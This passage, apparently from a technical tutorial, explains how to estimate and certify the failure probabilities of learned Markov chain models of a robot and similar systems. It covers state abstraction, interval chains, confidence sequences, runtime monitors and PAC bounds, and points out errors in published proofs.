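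AALERGIA chooses ε using a score that rewards fit to the runs and penalises extra states. Its search assumes that the score has a single peak as ε changes, but Wang and colleagues found that it can fluctuate. An assessor can also restrict merging by adding domain knowledge to the compatibility test, as *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) does in a car alarm example. For the robot, a suitable rule would forbid merging histories with different speeds.

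Even with plenty of data, merging fails when the observations leave out something important. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, tested a version of the algorithm on a simulated slot machine with two kinds of "bar" symbol that looked identical but changed the odds on the other reels. As in the robot example, the learned models were accurate overall but predicted poorly in the middle of a run. They approximated the overall probabilities of winning each prize well. But for a player who had bars on the first two reels and had not yet spun the third, the best achievable probability of having three bars after the next spin was 0.30, and the models gave 0.03 to 0.07.

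### Checking for memory

The most direct check is to add memory to the states and see whether the predictions change. An assessor can replace each state with a pair, the previous state and the present one, then estimate the chain again and repeat the query. For the robot that speeds up, the predictions stay the same, because "near" always follows "clear", and "clear" leads to "near" equally often whether or not the robot has already passed an obstacle. The predictions change only when the assessor includes two earlier states, which distinguish a first approach from one that follows another obstacle.

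A test of the chain's order makes this comparison formal. If earlier state h has no effect once we know the present state i, the expected number of moves from i to j after h is

n(h, i) · n(i → j) / n(i),

where n(h, i) is the number of visits to i that came from h. Large differences from the actual counts are evidence of memory. The number of comparisons grows quickly. Allowing for one extra state of memory adds up to 36 free probabilities for a four-state chain and 980,100 for a chain with a hundred states.

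Such tests also have little power when failures are rare. Suppose both collisions in the original 1,000 runs had happened on later approaches, so that 2 of the 64 later approaches and none of the 236 first approaches ended in collision. If all approaches were equally risky, both collisions would fall among the later ones with probability (64/300) × (63/299), or about 4.5%. This would be only weak evidence against equal risk, even though the assumed risks differ by a factor of 70.

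Another check compares the chain's predictions over several steps with what happened, preferably in runs the assessor did not use to build the chain. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* describes as central to the theory of these models, uses the fact that a Markov chain's k-step transition matrix is the kth power of its one-step matrix. The assessor estimates the k-step matrix directly from runs and compares it with the kth power of the estimated one-step matrix.

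The comparison has to include the unsafe state. The robot's chain correctly predicts that 21.3% of runs are back in "clear" after two moves, but it also predicts 1.6 collisions per 1,000 runs by then, when the true rate is 0.1 per 1,000. A set of 1,000 new runs would probably contain no collisions by that point, but that result has a probability of 21% under the chain, so the assessor couldn't reject the chain. With 10,000 new runs, the chain would predict about 16 collisions, and the assessor would probably see one or two at most.

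An overall accuracy score can hide such differences. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics*, a model without memory missed an intermediate shape of a small molecule, and adding ten steps of history recovered it. Yet the models with memory had a worse average error score, 0.273 compared with 0.204 without memory.

Passing these checks doesn't establish that the states are lumpable. Suppose the robot instead chose its speed at random for each approach, with 21% of approaches fast and the same collision risks as before. Earlier states would contain no information about the next approach, so the four-state chain would pass every test of memory and correctly answer all queries from "clear", including those with step limits. But it would still assign a collision risk of 0.67% to an approach that an observer could see was fast, when the true risk is 3%. To find this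 error, the assessor has to record speed and compare outcomes at different speeds.

### Abstractions with error bounds

Some methods try to bound the error from grouping. Delgrange and colleagues train a neural network to group situations into a finite set of latent states, so an expert doesn't have to define them. Training also produces a small model of the transitions between these states and a simplified copy of the original policy that takes these states as input. A model checker can analyse the result.

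Their bound uses the average one-step error. Let L_P be the average distance between the real distribution over next latent states and the model's prediction, and L_R the average error in predicted reward. The average difference in behaviour between a real situation and its latent state is then at most

(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, which gives less weight to later events. An assessor can estimate both errors from runs to within a chosen margin at a chosen confidence level (a PAC guarantee). But the bound can be far too loose for rare failures. With γ = 0.99, no reward error and L_P = 0.001, the bound is 0.099, about fifty times the robot's failure probability. Discounting also gives a failure after 200 steps only 13% of the weight of an immediate one.

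A related bound covers any two situations with the same latent state, but it weakens as the agent visits them less often. If each accounts for 1% of the agent's time, the bound in this example is 200 times larger, or 19.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Both bounds assume that the agent keeps returning to the same set of situations (restarting after each run is enough), that rewards are bounded, and that grouping never mixes safe and unsafe labels. They apply to the simplified policy, not the original network, so an assessor who plans to deploy the network also needs an argument that the two behave alike.

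Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored set of states. In one example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although the model's training data doesn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the agent gathers data, but this is a research agenda rather than a working method.

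Memory-based abstractions define states by recent history. For a single long recording, Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that keeps a sequence of past observations only if it occurs often enough and improves the prediction of the next observation by more than a threshold. The threshold limits the size of the model but doesn't bound the error in a failure probability, because a rare sequence that precedes most failures could fall below it.

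Abstraction refinement starts with coarse states and splits them when they cause a false alarm. LAR, the method in the paper on learning, abstraction and refinement, learns a chain and checks whether its failure probability exceeds a permitted limit. If it does, LAR collects the paths responsible and samples new runs to test whether the real system follows those paths as often as the chain predicts. If the alarm is false, LAR finds the transition whose probability the chain overstates most. A classifier then looks for a condition that separates the concrete states that made this transition from those that did not, and that condition becomes a new predicate.

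LAR correctly accepted all its test systems when the limits were set 20% above the true probabilities, and its models usually had far fewer states than those from other learning methods. But some of its models understated the risk considerably. One estimated a probability of 0.1458 when the true value was 0.2695. Five times as much data with the same predicates raised the estimate to 0.2286, so much of the error came from sampling.

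LAR bounds the error only when it reports a violation, by testing the suspect paths on new runs. When a chain meets the limit, LAR stops, and its proof that the real system also meets the limit assumes an unlimited number of runs. Vinzent and colleagues can safely stop at that point because their abstractions, built from a known environment model, never understate the danger. A learned chain can understate it. If the limit for a robot in "near" were 1%, LAR would accept the four-state chain's 0.85% and never split the state, even though the failure probability on a fast approach is 3.8%.

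## Putting intervals on the estimated transitions

Even with well-chosen states, each transition probability is estimated from a limited number of visits. The robot's collision risk of 0.0067 in "near", for instance, is based on two collisions in 300 visits. An assessor can put a confidence interval around each transition probability and then calculate the highest and lowest failure probabilities among the chains that fit those intervals. For the robot's complete runs, this is less precise than counting collisions, but it also bounds the failure probability from every state, which a monitor needs.

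### An interval for each transition

Each visit to a state is a trial that either leads to a particular next state or doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial interval therefore apply to transitions too, with n now standing for the number of visits. With 95% confidence for each interval separately, the robot's counts give:

| Transition | Count | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
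| clear → near | 300 of 1,270 | 0.198–0.274 | 0.2131–0.2606 |
| near → clear | 270 of 300 | 0.822–0.978 | 0.8603–0.9315 |
| near → finished | 28 of 300 | 0.015–0.172 | 0.0629–0.1321 |
| near → collision | 2 of 300 | 0–0.085 | 0.0008–0.0239 |

"Clear" needs only one interval because its two probabilities add up to 1.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) recommends the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, which is also narrower than Hoeffding's. Meggendorfer and colleagues list it as sound in *What Are the Odds?*, but Budde and colleagues warn that it contains the true value slightly less often than it should at high confidence levels when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Both conditions hold when a model has many transitions and failures are rare, so the exact interval is safer.

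An assessor can also bound a whole row at once, meaning all the probabilities of leaving one state. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) mentions the usual tool, an inequality named after Weissman. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute errors in a row with k possible next states add up to at most

√(2 · ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) / n).

For "near", the row bound is 0.179. The errors across a row sum to zero, so the collision estimate can be too low by at most half the bound, or 0.089. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin if the assessor divides δ equally among the three transitions. With ten next states, the row bound allows a 29% larger error in any single transition than Hoeffding's inequality, but it rules out large errors in many transitions at once.

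A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the transition probability before seeing the data. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, two collisions in 300 visits give a 95% credible interval from 0.0021 to 0.0238. Given the prior and the data, the true collision risk lies in this interval with probability 95%. A 95% confidence interval cannot be read this way for a single data set, but its coverage holds for every possible true value and requires no prior. The choice of prior strongly affects the credible interval when failures are rare. For example, a prior equivalent to 999 earlier visits without a collision lowers the upper limit from 0.024 to below 0.006. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for Markov models in general.

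### Finding the worst and best chain

An interval chain is the set of all Markov chains whose transition probabilities lie within given intervals. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of such models, describe the worst case as a game against an adversary called nature, which picks the probabilities. The robot's policy is fixed, so nature is the only player. A solver can find the highest failure probability in four steps:

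1. Set x to 1 for "collision" and to 0 for every other state.
2. For each state, rank the possible next states by their current x, highest first.
3. Give every transition its lower limit. Then distribute the remaining probability in order of rank, raising each transition to its upper limit before moving on to the next.
4. Recalculate x with these probabilities, and repeat from step 2 until the values settle.

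In "near", the three lower limits add up to 0.9240, leaving 0.0760 to distribute. "Collision" ranks first, so 0.0231 goes there, raising it to its upper limit of 0.0239. The other 0.0529 goes to "clear", raising it to 0.9132, and "finished" stays at its lower limit of 0.0629. In "clear", the probability of moving to "near" is set to its upper limit of 0.2606. The value of x(clear) rises from 0.0062 in the first round to 0.0077 and 0.0081 in the next two, and settles at 0.0082. Ranking the states in the opposite order gives the lowest failure probability, 0.0002.

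The values in this procedure approach the answer from below, so a solver that stops once they barely change may understate the worst case. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl use an unsound stopping rule of this kind. The paper's own program also calculates values that approach the answer from above, and it stops when the two sets of values are close enough. It solved models with a million states in under a minute.

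The procedure also lets each row vary independently, a property called rectangularity. This can make the result too pessimistic. If poor lighting made the robot approach fewer obstacles but hit a larger share of those it approached, the worst case would still combine many approaches with a high collision rate.

### Why the answer is wider than the count

Counting collisions in complete runs gave an interval from 0.0002 to 0.0072, while the interval chain gives 0.0002 to 0.0082. Most of the uncertainty in both comes from having seen only two collisions. Raising only the collision risk in "near" to its upper limit, with the other probabilities kept in proportion, gives a failure probability of 0.0071, close to the count's upper limit of 0.0072. Also raising the probability of approaching an obstacle increases it to 0.0081, and the uncertainty about returning to "clear" brings it to 0.0082.

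With the chain, we therefore add a separate margin of error for each uncertain step and assume that all the errors go in the harmful direction at once. The count avoids this because it directly estimates the combined result of all the steps.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.031 for the chain and 0.045 for the count of complete runs. The chain seems to do better only because the calculation adds the inequality's wide margin to the collision risk in "near" and then multiplies the sum by the probability of reaching "near".

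The upper limit of 0.0082 is also too low for a 95% guarantee. Each of the four intervals can be wrong with probability 5%, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. The standard correction, the union bound, divides δ among the intervals so that their error probabilities add up to at most δ. Dividing δ by four raises the limit to 0.0105. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* divides δ by the number of all conceivable transitions, which is 16 for the robot's four states and would raise the limit to 0.0128.

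An assessor can get a tighter bound by planning which limits the certificate needs. An upper bound needs only two, one on the probability of moving from "clear" to "near" and one on the collision risk in "near". The assessor can then assume the worst about the remaining approaches, which is that the robot always returns to "clear". With 2.5% of error probability for each limit, the bound is 0.0083. It falls to 0.0079 if the collision risk, which is the most uncertain, gets 4.9% and the other limit gets 0.1%. The assessor has to fix this division before seeing the data. Even the 0.0079 bound is looser than the one-sided bound from the count, which is 0.0063.

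The number of samples needed can be reduced further in larger models. Meggendorfer and colleagues used narrower intervals, estimated only one probability in rows with two next states, and left out transitions that can't affect the property. On nine benchmark queries, they matched the precision of the usual Hoeffding approach with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. The largest reduction was from 61,140 samples to 455.

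### Visit counts and repeated checks

The binomial interval assumes a number of trials fixed in advance. The assessor fixed the number of runs at 1,000, but the number of visits to "near", 300, depended partly on how often the robot returned to "clear" after earlier visits. A simple remedy is to choose a number beforehand, such as 250, and use only that many visits, starting from the first. If the runs include fewer than 250, the assessor leaves the row for "near" unbounded.

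Treating visits as independent trials also relies on the Markov property, as *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* acknowledges. If conditions differ between runs, visits in the same run may have similar outcomes, in which case 300 visits contain less information than 300 independent trials.

A more serious error is to recalculate an interval as data arrive and stop when the result is good enough. Suppose a robot fails in exactly 1% of its runs, so it should not pass a test that requires less than 1%. The assessor calculates the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate after every run and stops when that limit falls below 1%. The assessor can stop after 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three, and so on. The robot has a 5% chance of passing at run 299, but its chance of passing by run 773 is already about 11%.

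If testing continues indefinitely, the robot is certain to pass at some point. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for intervals including the Hoeffding and exact binomial. For some true probabilities, an interval that the assessor keeps recalculating will eventually exclude the true value, because the error of a running average shrinks roughly as 1/√n but occasionally exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

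They found the mistake in most published methods that alternate between sampling a decision process and solving an interval model. They couldn't find a case where the programs based on Hoeffding's inequality consistently failed, because the inequality gives intervals wide enough to cover the extra error. Sharper intervals remove that protection.

### Intervals that remain valid at any time

One solution is to give each check its own share of δ. If check number i gets δ · 6/(π²i²), the shares never add up to more than δ, however many checks there are. The first check gets 61% of δ and the tenth gets 0.6%.

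A confidence sequence is usually more efficient. It is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, so the assessor can stop at any time for any reason. Kueffner and colleagues build one by testing every candidate probability q. After k failures in n trials, one of their tests calculates

M(q) = B(k + 1, n − k + 1) / (qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ),

where B is the beta function. The numerator is the probability of the recorded sequence averaged over all possible failure rates, and the denominator is its probability if the rate is q. M starts at 1. If q is the true rate, M neither grows nor shrinks on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality says that it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The interval therefore consists of all q for which M has stayed below 1/δ.

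For two collisions in 1,000 runs, the upper limit is 0.0145, twice the 0.0072 of the exact interval, because the method allows stopping at any time. For "near" alone, the upper limit on the collision risk is 0.043 instead of 0.024. The method also solves the problem of random visit counts, because the interval is valid for any number of visits.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 combinations of methods on standard benchmark models. On average, a sound method from 2019 needed 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while their best new test needed 1.3 times as many. That test bounds the average value of the next state directly instead of bounding each transition separately. They attribute part of the gain to sampling the most informative actions, which an assessor recording a fixed policy can't do.

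### States with few visits

Suppose five of the 1,000 runs each passed once through a separate state, "near on a wet floor", and none collided there. The estimated collision risk is 0, but the exact 95% interval reaches 0.52. If the model has 300 transitions that share δ equally, the upper limit rises to 0.85.

A rarely visited state like this can dominate the worst case. The probability of entering it could be as high as 0.0116, so it alone could add 0.0116 × 0.52, or 0.006, to the upper limit on the failure probability. The count of complete runs doesn't change, because those five runs ended safely. A wide interval is still useful to a monitor when the robot is on a wet floor, because it shows that the records contain little evidence about the risk there.

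*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) tests whether intervals make monitors safer. The monitors receive only noisy observations, such as the apparent positions of vehicles on a runway, and estimate the risk of a violation within a set number of steps. Each monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the learned intervals. The benchmarks included a landing aircraft, two robots avoiding each other, and a game of snakes and ladders, with models of 101 to 21,520 states. The learning program was given the states and the possible transitions. In some tests, the researchers withheld some of the variables.

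They repeated each experiment ten times and compared the results, usually on 500 test sequences, with those of an ideal monitor that knew the true model. In one of the two-robot benchmarks, the monitor that used plain frequencies underestimated the risk in almost half of the sequences, though usually only slightly, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was largest in a model built to contain regions that runs almost never reach, where plain frequencies sometimes made dangerous situations look safe.

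The interval monitor noticeably underestimated risk in the snakes-and-ladders game when it lacked some of the variables, because its intervals don't cover grouping errors. On the largest airport models, where violations were rarer, no method came close to the ideal monitor.

The program could also restart the system in chosen states to collect data where the risk was still uncertain. In one benchmark, this gave an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but in another it made little difference. The interval monitor was slower than one based on plain frequencies. For one two-robot model, it took 110 seconds to train and 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 9 seconds and 1.8 milliseconds.

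The intervals in this study don't have a stated confidence level. Skurka and colleagues adapted a rule that Suilen and others proposed in 2022, which treats the limits of a starting interval as if they came from a certain number of earlier visits. With a starting interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 that counts as ten visits, the new limits for the robot's collision risk are

lower limit = (10 × 0.0001 + 2) / 310 = 0.0065

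upper limit = (10 × 0.9999 + 2) / 310 = 0.0387.

When new data contradict the interval, the rule gives the old limits less weight. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of visits n grows, but their width shrinks as 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. After 300,000 visits with 2,000 collisions, the interval would be 0.00003 wide, but the estimate would typically be off by about 0.00015, so the interval would contain the true value less than 10% of the time. This is why Meggendorfer and colleagues say that the rule precludes PAC guarantees. The monitors may still work well in practice, as the tests suggest, but a certificate can't use their intervals as confidence intervals.

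### One long run instead of many

Some systems can't be restarted, so the assessor has a single long recording. This changes little for transition probabilities if the Markov property holds, because each visit to a state is still an independent trial. Averages over the recording, such as the share of time spent in a hazardous state, are harder to bound because successive steps are correlated.

Suppose a system alternates between two modes and switches with probability 0.01 at each step. An estimate of the share of time spent in each mode from a 10,000-step recording is about as precise as one from 101 independent observations. Taking a single observation from each of 1,000 separate runs would give a more precise estimate, if each run starts in a mode drawn from the long-run distribution.

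Statisticians can measure how quickly a chain forgets its past with the pseudo-spectral gap:

γ_ps = the largest value of γ((P\*)ᵏPᵏ)/k over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here P is the transition matrix, P\* is the matrix of the same chain running backwards in time, and γ(M), the gap of M, is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of M. A small gap means that the chain's state stays correlated with its earlier states for many steps. For the two modes, the gap is 0.0396.

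Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, use the gap to bound average prediction errors. PAC-Bayes bounds cover a whole family of predictors at once, weighted by a probability distribution. For one fixed quantity between 0 and 1, their result says that with probability at least 1 − δ, its true average exceeds the observed average by at most

2λ(1 + 1/(nγ_ps))/(n − 10λ) + ln(1/δ)/(λγ_ps),

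where the assessor chooses λ between 0 and n/10 in advance. After a million steps of the two-mode system, the best choice of λ gives a margin of about 0.025 at 95% confidence. A million independent observations would give 0.0012. Even the larger recording would therefore be of little use for certifying a failure rate near 0.002.

Earlier bounds of this kind required the assessor to know or assume the gap. Karagulyan and Alquier instead estimate it with a method by Wolfer and Kontorovich. The method estimates the transition matrix from the recording, calculates the expression for γ_ps at each k from 1 to a limit K, and takes the largest result. A relative error of ε requires K to be about 2/ε. The number of steps needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(π\* · γ_ps³ · ε²), where π\* is the long-run share of time in the least visited state. A rarely visited state therefore makes it harder to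 tell how much information the rest of the recording provides.

In simulations, the bound with an estimated gap was almost as tight as the one with the true gap. But the guarantee applies only once the recording is long enough, and the required length depends on the unknown gap. If the system has a rare mode that it hasn't entered yet, the estimated gap could also be far too large.

In *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026) extend the estimate to continuous states by dividing the state space into a grid. They assume smooth transition probabilities and say the resulting confidence intervals are no longer strictly valid for a finite recording. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error after n steps shrinks as n^(−1/2) in one or two dimensions and as n^(−2/(d+2)) in d > 2 dimensions, and no method can do substantially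 better under their assumptions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 64 times as many steps.

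## From errors in transitions to a guarantee on the property

An interval chain turns errors in the transitions into a range for the failure probability, but only after the runs have been recorded. To plan the recording, an assessor needs to know how many visits to each state will bring the estimated failure probability within a chosen margin of the true value. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) answer this in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, both for a single property and for all the properties in a logic at once. ProbGuard, by Wang and Wei, relies on their theorems.

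### A tiny error that changes the answer

Their warning example has three states. From s₁, the system moves to s₂ with probability τ, moves to s₃ with probability τ, and otherwise stays in s₁. It never leaves s₂ or s₃. By symmetry, the probability of ever reaching s₂ from s₁ is 1/2, however small τ is.

Now suppose a learned chain underestimates the move to s₂ by η/2 and overestimates the move to s₃ by the same amount. Its probability of reaching s₂ is

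(τ − η/2) / (2τ) = 1/2 − η/(4τ).

If τ is 0.0001 and the learned probabilities are 0.000001 and 0.000199, each is wrong by less than 0.0001. But the learned chain reaches s₂ with probability 0.005 instead of 0.5. The system stays in s₁ for about 5,000 steps before it leaves, and where it goes then depends on the ratio of the two small probabilities, which a tiny absolute error can change greatly. After 10,000 visits to s₁, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.014 for each transition, more than a hundred times τ. The assessor would expect to see only one exit in each direction in those visits.

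### Conditioning

Bazille and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity they call conditioning. For a given target, call a state undecided if a run there has not reached the target but still can. A run stops being undecided when it reaches the target or enters a state from which the target is out of reach. Then

Cond = the lowest probability, over all undecided states, that a run stops being undecided within ℓ steps,

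where ℓ is the smallest number of steps that makes this probability positive for every undecided state. Their Theorem 4 compares two chains with the same support, meaning the same set of possible transitions. If the absolute errors in each row add up to at most η, the probabilities of reaching the target differ by less than

ℓ · η / Cond.

To derive this, let E be the largest difference for any undecided starting state. Follow the true chain for ℓ steps and then switch to the learned one. Using the wrong chain for ℓ steps costs at most η per step, or ℓη in total. By then, a share of at least Cond of the runs is decided, and both chains agree about those. The remaining runs are again in undecided states, where the difference is at most E. Therefore

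E ≤ ℓη + (1 − Cond) · E, which gives E ≤ ℓη / Cond.

In the three-state example, s₁ is the only undecided state, ℓ is 1 and Cond is 2τ. The bound is η/(2τ), twice the actual error of η/(4τ), because only half of a row's total error can move the result in one direction, as with Weissman's row bound. Each step therefore adds at most η/2 to the error, and the bound improves to ℓη/(2 · Cond), which equals the actual error in this example.

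For the robot, "clear" and "near" are both undecided. A run ends at the next move with probability 0.76 from "clear" but only 0.1 from "near", so Cond is 0.1 and errors can grow by a factor of ℓ/Cond = 10. A total error of 0.001 in each row could change the failure probability by up to 0.01 according to Theorem 4, or 0.005 according to the improved bound. Both figures exceed the estimate of 0.002. The bound holds for every starting state, so it also applies to a monitor's estimates in the middle of a run. The theorem is symmetric in the two chains, so the assessor can calculate Cond from the learned chain.

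### One property, all of CTL, all of LTL

A PAC guarantee for a learned chain limits the probability of an error above ε to δ, as in Wang and Wei's definition of accuracy. This error is in the probability of the property. Errors in the transition probabilities usually have to be much smaller. The margin ε is absolute, so ε = 0.1 allows a true probability of 0.1 to be estimated as 0. The information the assessor needs in advance depends on how many properties the guarantee covers.

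| Properties covered | Required knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one time-to-failure property | none about the transitions | same number of runs as counting |
| all CTL properties | all states and the support | possible, at a cost that depends on conditioning |
| all LTL properties | states and support are not enough | impossible |

A time-to-failure property concerns whether the system fails before it returns to its start state. The robot's collision query has this form if "finished" leads to a separate start state for the next run. Theorem 3 requires only that every run eventually fails or returns to the start. The failure probability computed from the chain equals the share of runs that failed, so conditioning doesn't matter and the error is that of a simple count.

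CTL (computation tree logic) describes states by what can or must happen from them, as in "a collision is still possible". The guarantee covers the probability that a run's next state fits such a description, that the run stays in such states forever, or that it stays in them until it reaches a state that fits another description. Bazille and colleagues reduce all three cases to reaching one set of states without first leaving another, and Theorem 5 extends the conditioning bound to that problem.

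The assessor needs to know the support, the set of transitions with positive probability, because a missing transition can change an answer completely. If no recorded run leaves s₁, plain frequencies give a chain that never leaves it, and the probability of reaching s₂ becomes 0 instead of 0.5. An assessor who knows that the exits exist can use Laplace smoothing, which adds a positive constant to the count of every possible transition. A known lower limit on all positive transition probabilities could replace knowledge of the support. Kueffner and colleagues point out that without either, no finite sample can rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability.

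Even when the support is known, the guarantee can't extend to a logic whose statements contain probability thresholds. In the three-state system, the probability of reaching s₂ is exactly 0.5, so the statement "the probability of reaching s₂ is at least 0.5" is true, but any underestimate makes it false in the learned model.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events along a whole run. Theorem 2 rules out a single guarantee that covers every LTL formula, using an argument from *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a system produces the symbols a and b with equal probability, and a learned chain gives b the probability 0.501. The probability that at most 5,005,000 of the first ten million symbols are b is 0.9992 in the true system and 0.0008 in the learned chain. An LTL formula can express this event by listing every permitted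 sequence of symbols.

More data would reduce the error of 0.001, but almost never to exactly zero, so a longer formula of the same kind would again separate the two chains. This can't happen in CTL because its path properties depend only on which set of states the run is in, whereas counting symbols requires memory that grows with the length of the formula.

The impossibility result applies to a single guarantee covering all LTL formulas. An assessor with suitable knowledge of the chain can still estimate the probability of one formula fixed in advance. Daca and colleagues also show that if the assessor knows a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities, a single guarantee can cover all properties that an automaton of limited size can check. If every transition probability has at most two decimal places, rounding the estimates recovers the exact chain with high probability.

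### The cost for the robot

To decide when to stop sampling, Bazille and colleagues use a rule by Chen, based on an inequality by Massart. For a probability with observed frequency p̂, the rule asks for

H = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2ε/3)²]

observations. Near p̂ = 1/2, this is almost the same number as in Okamoto's bound, but it is much smaller when p̂ is close to 0 or 1.

Theorem 6, the guarantee for all CTL properties, requires at least (1.1 · B)² · H\* visits to each state. B is the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all targets. H\* is the largest H over the transitions out of the state, computed with δ divided by the number of states that have more than one successor. B is squared because ε is squared in H, and the factor 1.1 allows for smoothing error.

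For the robot, B is 10 (calculated from the plain frequencies). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, splitting δ equally between "clear" and "near" gives 0.025 for each. The largest H in "near" is about 122, for the return to "clear", which has frequency 0.9. The theorem therefore requires 11² × 122, or about 14,700, visits to "near". At 0.3 visits per run, this takes about 49,000 runs. The theorem also requires 22,400 visits to "clear", which the first 17,600 runs would supply.

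The collision query alone needs at most 185 runs for the same ε and δ, by Okamoto's bound. Chen's rule would stop after 46 runs if none ended in a collision, which would happen about 91% of the time.

But an error of 0.1 is too large to be informative about a failure probability near 0.002. The 49,000 runs would guarantee only that the probability is below about 0.102, whereas counting collisions in 1,000 runs gave an upper limit of 0.0063. Reporting a failure probability of 0 without collecting any data would also be within 0.1 of the truth. With ε = 0.001, half the estimate, Theorem 6 requires about 96 million visits to "near", or 320 million runs. For the single query at the same ε, Okamoto's bound requires 1.84 million runs and Chen's rule about 20,000.

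The data from 49,000 runs would contain much more information than this guarantee uses. If 98 of 14,700 visits to "near" ended in a collision, the exact 95% confidence interval for that transition would be about 0.0054 to 0.0081. An interval chain uses this narrow interval, while Theorem 6 applies the same margin to every property, including those with probabilities near one half.

Smoothing also has a noticeable effect on rare failures. The paper adds to each count in row i the number

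αᵢ = nᵢ² · ε / (10 · kᵢ² · mᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of visits, kᵢ the number of possible successors and mᵢ the largest transition count in the row. This number grows in proportion to the visits, so its effect never fades. At ε = 0.1, it raises the robot's failure probability from 0.0020 to 0.0024 regardless of the number of runs. The paper's argument that the algorithm eventually stops assumes that the smoothed chain converges to the true one. For a fixed ε it doesn't, although its conditioning still settles at a finite value, which is enough for the algorithm to stop.

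### Gaps in the proof

Theorem 4 needs a bound on the total absolute error in each row. Bazille and colleagues derive one from Chen's rule, but their proof wrongly infers that a row's absolute errors add up to at most ε because each transition is within ε of its true probability. Errors of +0.1, −0.05 and −0.05 are all within 0.1, but their absolute values add up to 0.2. With k successors, the total can be as large as kε. The proof also uses the error probability for one transition as if it covered all transitions in the row.

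The margin is therefore too small by a factor of up to k. The simplest fix is to require an error of at most ε/k on each transition and to divide δ among all transitions rather than all states. This multiplies the required number of visits by a little more than k². For "near", which has three successors, that means about 160,000 visits, or 530,000 runs.

The repair needs far fewer runs with the improved version of Theorem 4. That version's bound depends on half the row's total error, which is at most ε when a state has two or three successors. The missing factor then cancels, and only δ needs correcting. Dividing δ among the robot's five transitions brings the requirement to about 17,800 visits to "near", or 59,000 runs.

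The gap is still serious for states with many successors. One of the paper's test systems has 200 states, each leading to all 200 with equal probability. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm stopped after about 80,000 transitions, or roughly 400 per state. Each transition out of a typical state had occurred about twice, so the errors in that row would add up to more than 0.5 on average, well above ε. Weissman's inequality would require about 7,300 visits per state to keep half the total below 0.1.

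The derivation also misplaces the maximum over successors. It puts the maximum inside the brackets of H, which selects the frequency furthest from 1/2 and so gives the smallest requirement. For "near", the requirement comes out as 60 instead of 122. Theorem 6 itself uses H\* and has the maximum in the right place.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) copied the version with the maximum inside. Its method learns chains that lead from a protected feature, such as gender, to a network's prediction, and checks whether the predictions differ too much between groups. The paper's income example has five states, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05. Impossible transitions, such as "male" to "female", have frequency 0, so the misplaced maximum always selects them and the rule requires 1,408 visits per state whatever the data. If the runs divide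 equally between the two genders, this takes just over 2,816 runs, close to the 2,850 the paper reports. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,408 visits guarantee a margin of about 0.043, not the intended 0.005. For a state with two equally likely outcomes, the correct rule would require about 106,000 visits.

Sun and colleagues also set the conditioning factor to 1, arguing that it only compensates for smoothing, which they don't use. But the three-state example involves no smoothing, and its errors still grow by a factor of 1/(4τ). Setting the factor to 1 is harmless when the prediction follows the feature in a single step, as in the income example, but unjustified for chains with loops, which their method can produce from recurrent networks.

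The analysis by Bazille and colleagues also has a problem with conditioning. To reduce the number of visits, they introduce a refined version that also treats a state as decided if it reaches the target with probability 1. This is valid for whether a run ever reaches the target. Theorem 6 also covers whether a run reaches the target before something else, and the refined version is not valid for that question.

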